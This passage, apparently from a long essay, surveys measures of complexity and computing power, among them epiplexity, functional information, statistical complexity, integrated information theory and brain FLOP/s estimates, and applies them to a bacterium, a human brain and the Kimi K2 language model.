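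Two other measures concern an object's history. Thermodynamic depth is the entropy of the possible paths that could have led to a system's present state. Shalizi objects in his online notebook *Complexity Measures* (1999) that calculating it would mean going back to the beginning of time. Assembly theory, developed by Lee Cronin, Sara Walker and others, uses the smallest number of joining steps needed to build an object, where each step can reuse pieces already made. Chemists have estimated this number for individual molecules, but Hector Zenil and other critics argue that the measure is ordinary data compression under a new name.

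### What an observer with limited computation can learn

Sophistication and logical depth measure different things but are closely linked. Ay and colleagues prove that any string whose effective complexity exceeds a certain threshold must have astronomically large logical depth. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) finds a similar link through the Busy Beaver function, which gives the longest time any program of a given length can run before halting. This function grows faster than any function a computer can calculate.

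High sophistication requires enormous depth, which a bacterium, a brain and an AI model's weights can't have because the processes that produced them took a limited time. In the strict sense all three are probably simple, because a short program containing the laws of physics could produce things like them, given random numbers and enough time. Nobody could run that program for long enough, so a measure that assumes unlimited computation leaves out most of what makes these systems hard for us to understand.

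Finzi and colleagues propose a measure for observers with limited computation, which they call epiplexity. Let X be a source of data and T the number of computing steps the observer can afford. Among all programs P that run within T steps and assign probabilities to the possible data, choose the one that minimises

|P| + average of log<sub>2</sub> (1 / P(X))

The first term is the epiplexity, the amount of structure the observer can find. The second is the amount of information that still looks random to that observer.

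Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule updates each cell based on its own state and the states of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so eight bits are enough to specify one. They applied a rule 48 times to rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. With rule 15, the models learned to do this almost at once. With rule 30, they made no progress, so the output was effectively random to them. With rule 54, they kept improving slowly as they found more patterns. The three rules are equally short, but only rule 54 produced high epiplexity.

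This also explains how the weights of the self-taught chess program can contain useful knowledge. The knowledge is new to any observer who lacks the computing power to rerun the training.

We can estimate epiplexity from an ordinary training run. A model's loss is the number of bits it would need to encode each new piece of data, given its predictions. Loss starts high and falls as the model learns. Adding up how far the loss at each step exceeds the final loss gives a rough figure for the information that the model has absorbed:

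bits learned ≈ Σ (loss at step i − final loss)

The total is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for very simple data, because it falls at once. Finzi and colleagues found the most learnable structure in web text, less in records of chess games, and the least in small images. More than 99 per cent of the information in the images was effectively random for the models.

The same method gives a rough figure for Kimi K2. If the loss falls with the number of training tokens D as (D<sub>0</sub>/D)<sup>β</sup>, the sum comes to

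β/(1 − β) × D<sub>0</sub><sup>β</sup> × D<sup>1−β</sup>

DeepMind researchers fitted such a curve to their own language models in 2022 and found that β was about 0.28 and D<sub>0</sub><sup>β</sup> about 411. For K2's 15.5 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 7×10<sup>11</sup> bits after unit conversion, or 90 gigabytes. That is less than a tenth of the size of K2's weights at eight bits per parameter. The constants come from older models and different text, and a more rigorous way of measuring epiplexity usually gives a figure several times lower, so 90 gigabytes is probably too high. No similar estimate exists for a brain. Making one would require a record, from birth onwards, of how well someone predicts what they see and hear.

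Epiplexity can also vary greatly with the observer. In another experiment with rule 54, models given more computation learned more patterns at first. Beyond a certain amount of computation, applying the simple rule repeatedly worked better, and the measured epiplexity suddenly dropped. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, notes that epiplexity can also collapse if the observer receives the code that generated the data. The 90 gigabytes therefore describe what one kind of learner could get from a body of text, and a different learner might get more or less.

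### Functional information

Robert Hazen, Jack Szostak and colleagues measure complexity by what a thing does. They choose a function, such as binding to a particular molecule, and ask what fraction F of all possible configurations perform it at least as well as the one in question:

functional information = −log<sub>2</sub> F

If one code in 10,000 opens a lock, the working code has about 13.3 bits of functional information. If ten of the 10,000 codes open it, the figure falls to about 10 bits. Parts of a system that could vary without affecting its function add no functional information, which helps when comparing genomes with bloated software.

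We can measure F for proteins by experiment. In 2001 Anthony Keefe and Szostak searched trillions of random proteins for ones that bind ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. They estimated that about one in 10<sup>11</sup> could do so, which gives an F of roughly 37 bits. Specifying all 80 random amino acids in such a protein would take about 346 bits, so most of its sequence was free to vary.

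No one knows what fraction of DNA sequences would produce a living cell, but we can set an upper limit on the functional information. The stripped-down bacterium with 473 genes has about 531,000 base pairs. Even if no other sequence of that length worked, its functional information for "grows and divides in the laboratory" would be about 1.1 million bits. *E. coli* also grows and divides in the laboratory, so its figure for that function should be no higher, as long as the extra base pairs in its longer genome could vary without doing harm. Surviving in a gut is more demanding and would probably give a higher figure.

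For neural networks, the corresponding question is how many parameter settings work as well as the trained ones. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose estimated the size of the region around a trained network where other settings behave much the same. A smaller region is harder to hit by chance, so it takes more information to specify. They found that this information increases as a language model trains. Their method covers only the neighbourhood of one solution, and very different settings elsewhere might work equally well, so the functional information of the whole network could be lower. There is no published figure for Kimi K2, and for a brain we would first have to agree on which function to measure.

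### Can anyone calculate these numbers?

Shalizi complains in his notebook that a new complexity measure seems to appear every few months, usually one that nobody can compute for anything they care about. These measures are also "almost never related to any other variable", so they don't help explain how or when things become complex. Shalizi cites the physicist Rolf Landauer, who in 1988 called most work in the area "conspicuously vacuous" but made an exception for thermodynamic depth, a measure that Shalizi and the physicist James Crutchfield later criticised. Shalizi also asks whether it is clear that humans are more complex than whales, or that any organism is more complex than a hurricane.

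The charge is fair for effective complexity, sophistication and logical depth, which have produced theorems and upper limits but no measured value for any of the three reference systems. Epiplexity does somewhat better, because in one experiment it was related to how well models did on a later task. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and one with the final position first. The second format was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. Models trained on it were later much better at judging who was winning than models trained on the first, but the two groups did equally well on chess puzzles.

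Shalizi's preferred alternative is statistical complexity, which grew out of work by Peter Grassberger and by Crutchfield and Karl Young in the 1980s. Suppose we watch a process over time and want to predict what it will do next. We can put two past histories in the same group if they lead to the same predictions. Each group is called a causal state, and together the states form the smallest model that predicts as well as the full history does. Statistical complexity is the entropy of these states:

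C = −Σ P(s) log<sub>2</sub> P(s)

where P(s) is the fraction of time that the process spends in state s. In other words, C is how much a process has to remember about its past in order to produce its future.

Haslinger, Klinkner and Shalizi (2010), in *The Computational Structure of Spike Trains*, applied the measure to neurons by recording whether a neuron fired in each millisecond. The simplest simulated neuron has a 4 per cent chance of firing every millisecond, whatever happened before. Its past doesn't help predict its future, so it has one causal state and a complexity of zero, even though its firing is random. A second neuron has to rest for five milliseconds after each spike. It has six states, one for being ready to fire and five for the stages of rest. It spends five sixths of its time ready and a thirtieth in each of the other states, so its complexity should be about 1.04 bits.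 The method estimated 1.05 bits from 200 seconds of simulated firing.

| Simulated neuron | Causal states | Statistical complexity (bits) | Randomness (bits per millisecond) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires at random | 1 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Rests for 5 ms after a spike | 6 | 1.05 | 0.20 |
| Rests, then fires in bursts | 17 | 3.16 | 0.25 |

The first and third neurons are about equally random but differ greatly in complexity, a distinction that description length does not make. Haslinger and colleagues also analysed a real neuron from the part of a rat's brain that responds to its whiskers. They report that real recordings can need hundreds of states or more. Since C cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of states, even a thousand states would mean at most 10 bits for one neuron's output.

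Researchers can calculate statistical complexity for only a small piece of a living system. The amount of data limits how much of the past the method can cover. Half an hour of recording guarantees reliable estimates for only about the last 20 milliseconds of a neuron's history, while a person can remember things for decades. We also can't multiply one neuron's figure by 86 billion to get the brain's, because neurons influence one another.

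*The Organization of Intrinsic Computation* (Feldman, McTague and Crutchfield, 2008) mentions a medical use of related measures, in which plotting structure against randomness in brain scans reliably separated healthy brains from those with the thinning associated with Alzheimer's disease. This is the kind of link to another variable that Shalizi wants. The paper's own survey compared many mathematical systems using excess entropy, the amount of information that a process's past shares with its future. It found no general relationship between structure and randomness, so the popular idea that complexity always peaks halfway between order and chaos is wrong.

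We can set an upper limit on Kimi K2's statistical complexity, C, without an experiment. The model's next token depends only on the text in its context window, which holds at most about 128,000 tokens from a vocabulary of about 160,000. Specifying that text takes at most about 2.2 million bits, or 280 kilobytes, so C cannot exceed that. This is a tiny fraction of the model's size because C counts only the information the model must retain while it writes. It excludes the rule that turns each state into a prediction, which takes a trillion parameters in Kimi K2.

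## Interaction among the parts

Neuroscientists have designed measures of how the parts of a brain interact. The measures are meant to reflect both that different areas specialise, for example in colour or movement, and that they work together closely enough to produce one coherent view of the world.

### Neural complexity

Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Gerald Edelman put both facts into one number, neural complexity, in *A measure for brain complexity* (1994). Take a system X of n units whose states vary over time. Its integration is

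I(X) = Σ H(X<sub>i</sub>) − H(X)

where H is entropy, the uncertainty about a state in bits. Integration is zero if the units are independent, and it grows as they come to depend on one another. Neural complexity compares the integration of the whole with that of smaller groups:

C<sub>N</sub>(X) = Σ<sub>k=1…n</sub> [ (k/n) I(X) − ⟨I(X<sub>k</sub>)⟩ ]

where ⟨I(X<sub>k</sub>)⟩ is the average integration of all groups of k units. The score is high when small groups look independent but the whole does not. *Generalized decomposition of multivariate information* describes the resulting curve as an upside-down U, low for units that ignore one another, low again for units in lockstep, and highest somewhere in between.

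The three systems below, each made of three on-off units, show how the formula works and where it fails. In the first, the units are independent. In the second, all three are copies of one random bit. In the third, the parity triple, two units are random and the third is on when exactly one of them is on. Any two of its units look unrelated, but together they determine the third.

| System | Integration of the whole | Average integration of pairs | Neural complexity |
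|---|---|---|---|
| Independent units | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three copies of one bit | 2 | 1 | 2/3 + 1/3 + 0 = 1 |
| Parity triple | 1 | 0 | 1/3 + 2/3 + 0 = 1 |

The copies and the parity triple have the same neural complexity, although the copies only repeat one another and the triple holds a bit that can't be found in any single unit or pair of units. Their scores also match when both systems have more units. Neural complexity depends only on how much information two groups of units share when the system is split, and the groups share exactly one bit for every split of n copies or of n units that obey a parity rule.

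Other arrangements score far higher than copies. Buzzi and Zambotti (2009), in *Approximate Maximizers of Intricacy Functionals*, rescale the measure to compare systems of different sizes. On their scale, copies score less than one bit however many there are, while the maximum score grows by about a quarter of a bit for every on-off unit. The highest-scoring systems are half as random as they could be. In these systems, nearly every group with fewer than half of the units looks random, and nearly every larger group almost determines the state of the remaining units.

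No one can run this calculation on a brain, because each extra unit doubles the number of groups to check. *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke, 2025) puts the practical limit at about 20 units.

### Joint information inside language models

A newer method, partial information decomposition, can separate copies from parity. It divides what two sources reveal about a target into four amounts:

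I(X<sub>1</sub>, X<sub>2</sub>; Y) = redundancy + unique to X<sub>1</sub> + unique to X<sub>2</sub> + synergy

Redundancy is information that either source gives by itself, and synergy is information that only the two together give. One common rule sets redundancy to the smaller of I(X<sub>1</sub>; Y) and I(X<sub>2</sub>; Y). Under this rule, with two of the three units as sources and the third as the target, the copies have one bit of redundancy and no synergy, and the parity triple has one bit of synergy and no redundancy.

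In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) propose calling an AI system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergy about the task's outcome. That would make such claims testable, but the result can depend on the rule used to measure redundancy. Several rules exist, and some of the principles behind them contradict each other. The full decomposition also becomes unmanageable at about six sources.

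Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, avoid this limit by analysing units in pairs. Their units are mostly attention heads, the parts of a language model that pass information between tokens. They recorded the strength of each head's output at every token while a model wrote a 100-token answer. They then calculated synergy and redundancy over time for every pair of heads and ranked the heads from most synergistic to most redundant.

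In Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, the middle layers were the most synergistic, and the first and last layers were mostly redundant. A DeepSeek model built from experts, as Kimi K2 is, showed the same pattern with the experts as units. Earlier work had found a similar pattern in the human brain, with redundancy in areas for sensing and movement and synergy in areas for complex thought. One model lacked the layer pattern at the start of training and developed it as it learned. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the attention heads lowered scores on a mathematics test more than adding noise to random or redundant heads.

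This is good evidence that joint information matters to how these models work. It doesn't show whether a model has more joint information than a brain, because the ranking compares heads only with other heads in the same model. As Riedl and Rosas note, the method also covers only pairs. It reduces each head's output to a single number per token, so it could miss anything that depends on the content of the output.

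More synergy is not always better. Riedl and Rosas describe an experiment in which ten AI agents each named a number, trying to make the sum match a hidden target. The agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Synergy and redundancy together predicted how well a group did, but neither did alone. A group seems to need some redundancy to keep its members working towards the same goal.

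### How to calculate Φ

Tononi went on to build a theory of consciousness around integration. According to integrated information theory (IIT), which dates from 2004, a physical system is conscious if its causal powers as a whole exceed those of its parts, and if no overlapping system does better. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, explain the current version, which runs roughly as follows:

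1. Pick a candidate system. Divide it into units, and choose the states a unit can be in and the length of a time step.
2. For the system's present state, work out the probability of every possible state one step earlier and one step later, treating all states as equally likely beforehand.
3. Cut the system into parts that no longer influence one another, and calculate how much less the parts reveal about the past and future than the whole did.
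4. Repeat this for every possible cut. The smallest loss is the system's integrated information, φ<sub>s</sub>.
5. Repeat everything for all overlapping candidates and all grains. Only the candidate with the highest φ<sub>s</sub> counts as conscious.
6. Inside that system, measure the integrated information of each set of units and of the relations among the sets. The total is Φ, the quantity of consciousness.

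Step 4 matters most. Because only the least damaging cut counts, a system scores high only if it has no weak point.

The idea is easier to see in a two-unit example that uses an earlier, simpler formula for Φ, measured in bits. If two on-off units swap states at every step, the pair's present state carries two bits of information about its previous state, enough to determine it completely. But neither unit's present state carries any information about its own previous state, so cutting the pair in two loses both bits, and Φ is 2. If each unit kept its own state instead, the cut would lose nothing and Φ would be 0.

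The number of possible cuts grows rapidly with the number of units. *Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats* (Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues, 2011) reports 115,975 ways to divide ten units into parts. For the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, there are about 4.8×10<sup>457</sup>.

Barrett and colleagues point out that the formulas for Φ work only if a system's present state alone fixes the probabilities of its next state. At most levels of detail, a brain's next state also depends on earlier states, so Φ has no definite value and faster computers would not be enough to calculate it. Researchers have calculated Φ only for toy networks, not for any real physical system. Claims that a brain has a higher Φ than a computer therefore rest on arguments about how the two are built.

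### Φ for computers and language models

Under IIT, as *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024) explains, feed-forward networks, in which signals travel only from input to output, cannot be conscious because integrating information requires feedback. In the current formula, a cut can block influence in just one direction. Blocking the influence of later units on earlier ones loses nothing, because there was none, so the smallest loss is zero. Under the earlier formula, a feed-forward network could score above zero. For example, a pair of units scores one bit if the first is random and passes its state to the second but gets nothing back.

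Ordinary computers contain feedback, but they fare little better. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that a physical computer would probably break down into many parts with no meaningful causal structure, whatever software it runs. The theory applies to the chips, and a program has no causal powers beyond theirs. According to *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch therefore hold that a computer running a flawless simulation of a human brain would not be conscious, but that a silicon brain whose circuits copied the causal structure of a real brain would be.

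Language models are hard to classify. Each token passes through Kimi K2's 61 layers in order, which is feed-forward, but the output then becomes part of the next input, which is feedback. If IIT is right that only hardware counts, this feedback is irrelevant, because the chips would divide into the same small parts whether they ran a language model or a spreadsheet.

If someone rejected that part of the theory and treated the abstract network as the system, the loop would lift the model's score above zero, but not by much. The intermediate results that the model stores for earlier tokens feed only into the same layer or later ones, so only the chosen token gets back from the last layer to the first. With a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, cutting the loop there would lose at most about 17 bits per token, no matter how many parameters the model had. A brain has feedback at almost every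 stage, so any single cut of this kind would lose more information.

*Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs* (2026) rewards a language model during training for a quantity called intrinsic information. It uses this simpler quantity instead of Φ, which it describes as impractical to calculate for large systems. Intrinsic information covers only whether the system has causal power over itself. It leaves out whether the whole exceeds its parts, which Φ is mainly meant to measure. The paper also stresses that a model with such features need not be conscious.

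### Aaronson's grids

The physicist Max Tegmark challenged the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to support his doubts about the theory with a calculation. Aaronson responded in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* by looking for systems that score too high. He used expander graphs, networks with few connections per unit in which any cut between two large parts severs many connections. If we wire simple logic gates this way, or even in a flat grid, Φ grows without limit as we add gates. A big enough grid would exceed any Φ that a brain might have, even with every gate switched off.

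In a 14-page reply titled "Why Scott should stare at a blank wall and reconsider", Tononi accepted that a large grid would be conscious. He argued that someone who stares at a blank wall still experiences an expanse of space, which IIT attributes to grid-like connections among neurons.

In *Integrated Information Theory*, Aaronson objects that Tononi relies on intuition only when it supports his theory. Aaronson points out that Tononi counts the low Φ of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, in the theory's favour because the cerebellum seems unconscious. But a grid of idle logic gates also seems unconscious, and Tononi tells critics to ignore that intuition.

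Barrett and colleagues defend the theory by denying that a high Φ simply means more consciousness. They propose describing a conscious state by several numbers, such as the average of Φ, how much the contents vary and how intricate they are. An idle grid would score high only on the first, because its experience would never change and would contain only empty space. This makes the theory easier to believe, but it also means that Φ alone can't rank systems by complexity in any ordinary sense. An idle grid of identical gates can have a high Φ even though it does nothing and a few lines of text can describe it.

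### A complexity test for unconscious patients

Since no one can calculate Φ for a brain, researchers measure other quantities that should correlate with it. Barrett and colleagues call these proxies rather than approximations, because an approximation needs a well-defined value to be close to. In simple simulations, changing one setting often moves different proxies in opposite directions.

Many proxies use Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from research on file compression. We turn a signal into 0s and 1s, for example by writing 1 whenever it is above its average. Then we read from left to right and cut off a piece as soon as it differs from every earlier piece. Ten zeros split into four pieces (0, 00, 000, 0000), while 0100011011 splits into six (0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11). A million zeros make about 1,400 pieces, and a million random 0s and 1s make around 50,000. To compare long and short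 recordings, we can divide the number of pieces by the number expected for a random string of the same length, as *Why We Experience Society Differently* (2025) does for simulated changes of opinion.

*EEG Lempel-Ziv Complexity vis-à-vis Autocorrelation Function* (2026) cites studies in which the complexity of brain recordings fell under the anaesthetic propofol and during non-REM sleep, when people dream less. But random noise gets the highest score, as it does with description length.

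The perturbational complexity index (PCI), which Adenauer Casali and colleagues introduced in 2013, largely solves this problem by testing the brain's response to a disturbance. A magnetic coil held against the head delivers a brief pulse to the brain, and electrodes on the scalp record the response. Software averages the responses to many pulses to remove most of the background noise, then makes a table with a 1 wherever a part of the cortex responded at a given moment and a 0 everywhere else. PCI is the Lempel-Ziv complexity of this table, adjusted for the proportion of 1s. A response scores low if it stays near the coil or spreads in the same form everywhere, so only a response that is both widespread and varied scores high.

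In 2016 Silvia Casarotto and colleagues set the threshold for consciousness at a PCI of 0.31. They based it on 150 people whose state they could check, either from responses at the time or from later reports of whether they had experienced anything. All the conscious people scored above 0.31 and all the unconscious people below it. The researchers then tested 38 minimally conscious patients, who show slight but definite signs of awareness, and 36 of them (95 per cent) scored above the threshold. So did 9 of 43 patients in a vegetative state, who show no such signs.

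The perfect score slightly overstates the test's accuracy, since the researchers chose the threshold to fit those 150 people. The result for the minimally conscious patients is a fairer test, and still impressive. The nine vegetative patients may have been conscious without being able to show it, or the test may have been wrong about them, and there is no independent way to find out. Barrett and colleagues think the results support the general idea that consciousness involves integration and variety, but not the specific claims of IIT, because rival theories can also explain the results. The 0.31 threshold comes from human brains and one way of recording them, so it has no meaning for a bacterium or a language model.

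### Evolving simulated animals

Edlund and colleagues tested whether integration rises with ability. They used simulated animals small enough for them to calculate Φ exactly with the earlier formula. Each animal had 12 on-off units: six sensors, two motors and four internal units that could serve as memory. Its task was to get through a maze of walls, each with one door. A signal in each doorway showed the direction of the next door, but it vanished as soon as the animal moved on, so the animal had to remember it.

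The team ran 64 experiments, each with 300 animals evolving for 50,000 generations. The best animal reached 88 per cent of the maximum score, compared with 93 per cent for a controller that the researchers wrote by hand. Across the 64 experiments, final performance had a rank correlation of 0.94 with Φ, 0.63 with the amount of information that the sensors gave about the next movement, and 0.34 with the total information that the network carried from one step to the next.

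Memory probably explains much of the high correlation. The runs fell into two groups, those that used the doorway signal and those that didn't, and using it required at least one bit of memory. Edlund and colleagues also warn that fitness cannot rank organisms that live differently, such as an elephant and an ant. Their result supports Φ as a sign of skill among similar animals doing the same task, but not as a scale that could include *E. coli*, a person and Kimi K2.

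Heesom-Green and colleagues got a less encouraging result with larger networks, which used more energy in some runs. They simulated a population of 150 agents that looked for food and avoided poison in a world where the colours of both changed with the seasons. The population evolved for 400 generations, and each agent also learned during its lifetime.

When the networks used no energy, the number of seasons did not affect how they evolved. Networks that used energy evolved to be smaller but performed about as well, and they were smallest in the world with the most seasons, where food was harder to get. This fits the hypothesis that animals can evolve large brains only if they take in enough energy to run them.

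To measure structure, the researchers replaced neural complexity with a ratio. They calculated how far a network divides into separate modules (M) and how short the paths between its units are (E), then divided the smaller value by the larger. Structure increased over the generations. But when they assigned fitness scores at random, networks of a given size still had much the same structure, so the increase seems to have been mostly a side effect of growth. The ratio is also a crude substitute, because a network with very low values of both M and E can still score close to 1. All the networks were feed-forward, so each would have a Φ of zero under the current version of IIT, regardless of how well it found food.

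### Dynamic depth

In *Complexity and Dynamical Depth* (2014), the anthropologist Terrence Deacon and the philosopher Spyridon Koutroufinis argue that all the usual measures overlook what separates living things from machines. They point out that "frog soup", a frog's molecules stirred into a uniform mixture, has a longer description than the living frog. They propose counting a system's levels of self-generated order, each built on the one below.

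| Level | What the system tends to do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run down until nothing more happens | gas in a box, clockwork, all computers so far |
| 2 | Form patterns for as long as energy flows in from outside | whirlpools, the hexagonal cells in heated oil |
| 3 | Create and repair the conditions that keep it going | single cells such as bacteria |
| Higher | Build further levels out of units that are themselves alive | slime mould colonies, frogs, brains |

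A whirlpool depends on a flow of water that it helps to use up and does nothing to maintain. But a bacterium looks for food, repairs itself and copies itself, so it helps to produce the conditions it needs. On this measure, Kimi K2 and a pocket calculator are both at level 1, and *E. coli* is at level 3.

The case for putting computers at level 1 is that a mechanical device could, in principle, carry out any operation of an electronic one. Deacon and Koutroufinis allow that clockwork could reach a higher level if its own movements rearranged its gears. Training a neural network seems similar, since each step changes the parameters that direct the next. Their 2012 draft, *Information, complexity, and dynamic depth*, gives a partial answer: a robot that seeks out a charger may seem to look after itself, but its aims come from its designers. A better reason to keep Kimi K2 below a bacterium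 is that the model does nothing to build or repair the chips it runs on. This difference is real, but it concerns self-maintenance, which a system could lack while still solving very hard problems.

The levels are also too coarse for many comparisons. Every computer falls at the same level, and Deacon and Koutroufinis give no number for a human mind. They expect it to be far deeper than a frog, but they are unsure how to count its levels because human thought also depends on language and society.

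## Counts of parts and rates of operation

Most of the measures discussed so far are too hard to calculate for a whole brain or a large language model, so forecasters usually compare counts of parts (neurons, synapses and parameters) or rates of operation (FLOP/s) instead. Some people also use neuron counts to estimate how much different animals matter morally. These numbers are fairly easy to get, but it is much harder to say which part of a brain corresponds to which part of a machine.

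### Why a parameter is not a synapse

A human brain has about 100 to 1,000 times as many synapses as Kimi K2 has parameters. The gap in neurons is wider. Each of K2's experts contains 2,048 artificial neurons, according to its technical report, for a total of about 47 million. The brain has 86 billion neurons, about 1,800 times as many. But each of K2's artificial neurons has about 21,500 parameters, three times the number of synapses on an average neuron in the brain.

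These ratios are less useful because a parameter doesn't do the same job as a synapse. A parameter is a fixed number that the network multiplies by in the same way every time. A synapse acts only when a spike, a brief electrical pulse, arrives from another neuron. Even then it may do nothing, because synapses release their chemicals with a probability that ranges from below 10 per cent to above 90 per cent. When a synapse does respond, the effect rises and fades over milliseconds.

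Networks can also reuse parameters in a way that brains can't reuse synapses. Many image-recognition networks apply the same small set of parameters to every part of a picture, while the brain needs separate synapses for each part of the visual field. A network could therefore do the same job as a piece of brain with far fewer parameters than that piece has synapses.

An artificial neuron is an even greater simplification. Its output is a single number, which people often compare to a real neuron's firing rate. A real neuron receives most of its inputs on branches called dendrites, which can combine nearby signals before they reach the cell body. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes a 2003 finding that predicting the output of one such neuron takes an artificial network of at least two layers, one for the dendrites and one for the cell body. Real neurons also influence one another through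 chemicals that spread between cells and through direct electrical connections, which have no counterpart in artificial neurons.

### How much computing power is enough?

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) tries to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any mental task a human brain can do. Carlsmith, a philosopher, consulted more than 30 experts and wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to forecast when advanced AI might arrive.

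He compares the problem to building a bridge. Suppose we want to know whether we have enough bricks to bridge a river, and the only existing bridge contains 100,000 bricks. Then 100,000 bricks are enough, though a better design might need far fewer. If the existing bridge is steel, it makes little sense to ask how many bricks it is "equivalent" to, but we can still work out a number of bricks that would do the same job.

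"The FLOP/s equivalent to the brain" is unclear in the same way, and Carlsmith discusses four things it could mean:

- **The least computing power that any program would need to do what a brain does.** Studying brains can't tell us this, because brains may be inefficient.
- **The power needed by a program that also works like a brain.** This depends on how close the likeness has to be.
- **The power needed by a program that engineers could actually find.** This depends on training methods as well as on brains.
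- **A number from some other analogy with computers.** Carlsmith thinks these analogies either collapse into the first two meanings or raise new problems.

Carlsmith therefore estimates how much computing power would be sufficient, assuming the right software, enough memory, and connections fast enough to keep the processors busy. This quantity is well defined, although his estimates of it are very uncertain.

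### Counting spikes

Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the work of imitating the brain's signals. A process inside a neuron can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals that the neuron sends to other cells. So a program that got all those signals right could leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry. For signals between neurons, the calculation is

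(10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) = 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> spikes through synapses per second

and at 1 to 100 FLOP for each of those, the total is 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.

Many earlier estimates used higher firing rates, some as high as 100 spikes per second. But by one calculation that Carlsmith cites, an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

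One FLOP per spike is enough if the spike only adds the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. The higher figure of 100 allows for complications, such as effects that change over time, to which one researcher allots 40 FLOP.

The program also has to calculate when each neuron fires. Simple models need 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of charged atoms through the cell's membrane, needs about a million, or 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s for 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, which is the top of Carlsmith's range.

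Dendrites might add little to the computation needed to simulate a neuron. If a simulated neuron adds up 1,000 inputs at one FLOP each and then applies a function that takes 10 FLOP, the total is 1,010 FLOP. Splitting the inputs among ten branches of 100, each of which applies its own 10-FLOP function before passing on the result, raises the total only to 1,120. However, this example counts every input at every step. If the program instead does work at a synapse only when a spike arrives, recalculating every branch a thousand times a second could easily take more computation than all the synapses together.

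Carlsmith guesses that the same amount of computation would also cover learning and the brain's other signals, because they are mostly slower or less precise than spikes, but he is unsure about learning in particular.

Researchers who count events inside cells get much higher numbers. Carlsmith lists two estimates of about 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second, one based on proteins and the other on microtubules, the tiny tubes that help a cell keep its shape. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* cites an estimate that a neuron performs about 10<sup>3</sup> operations per second through ordinary electrical activity, or 10<sup>13</sup> if a quantum effect lets protein fibres process information. The higher figure would give almost 10<sup>24</sup> operations per second for 86 billion neurons.

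This is speculative, and models that ignore such processes already predict neurons' behaviour fairly well. In laboratory tests that Carlsmith reviews, simple models captured 60 to 82 per cent of the predictable spikes of pyramidal neurons, a common type in the cortex. But the tests fed current straight into the cell body, so they provide little evidence about dendrites.

The mechanistic method could also give numbers that are too high. If we applied it to a computer chip, we might count one FLOP each time a transistor could switch. The V100, a graphics chip, has about 20 billion transistors and runs at about a billion cycles per second, which would give 2×10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s. Its real speed is about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, or 200,000 times less, because one arithmetic operation takes many transistors. One useful step of thought could likewise take many spikes.

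### Scaling up from the retina and the visual cortex

Another method is to find a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and then scale up to the whole brain. Carlsmith's shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), covers two versions of this method.

One way to estimate the brain's computing speed starts with the retina, the layer of tissue at the back of the eye that does the first stage of visual processing. The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, and estimated that this takes 10<sup>9</sup> calculations per second. The whole brain is 10<sup>3</sup> to 10<sup>6</sup> times larger than the retina, depending on whether we compare them by mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. That gives 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> calculations per second for the brain.

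But the retina does more than Moravec assumed. For example, it can anticipate where a moving object will be, and it adapts to different levels of light. Neural networks that predict the retina's actual output seem to need about 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, and the same scaling gives 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s for the brain. These networks may use more computation than necessary, since their designers were trying to predict the retina's signals accurately rather than minimize computation. The two estimates for the retina differ by a factor of at least 10,000, even before scaling to the brain.

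The other version starts with the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP to classify a picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that rate takes 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s. For his middle estimate, Carlsmith assumes that recognising images as well as people do would take 100 times as much, or 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s. He also assumes that the task uses 1 per cent of the visual cortex, or 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the whole brain. Dividing 10<sup>12</sup> by that share of the brain gives 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s. Less and more demanding assumptions give a range from 10<sup>13</sup> to 3×10<sup>17</sup>, but Carlsmith calls these inputs "very made-up".

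### Limits from energy and communication

Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3×10<sup>−21</sup> joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7×10<sup>21</sup> bits per second. An ordinary computer erases bits whenever it does arithmetic. On the same power, it could do at most about 7×10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s if each operation erased one bit, or about 10<sup>21</sup> if each erased eight.

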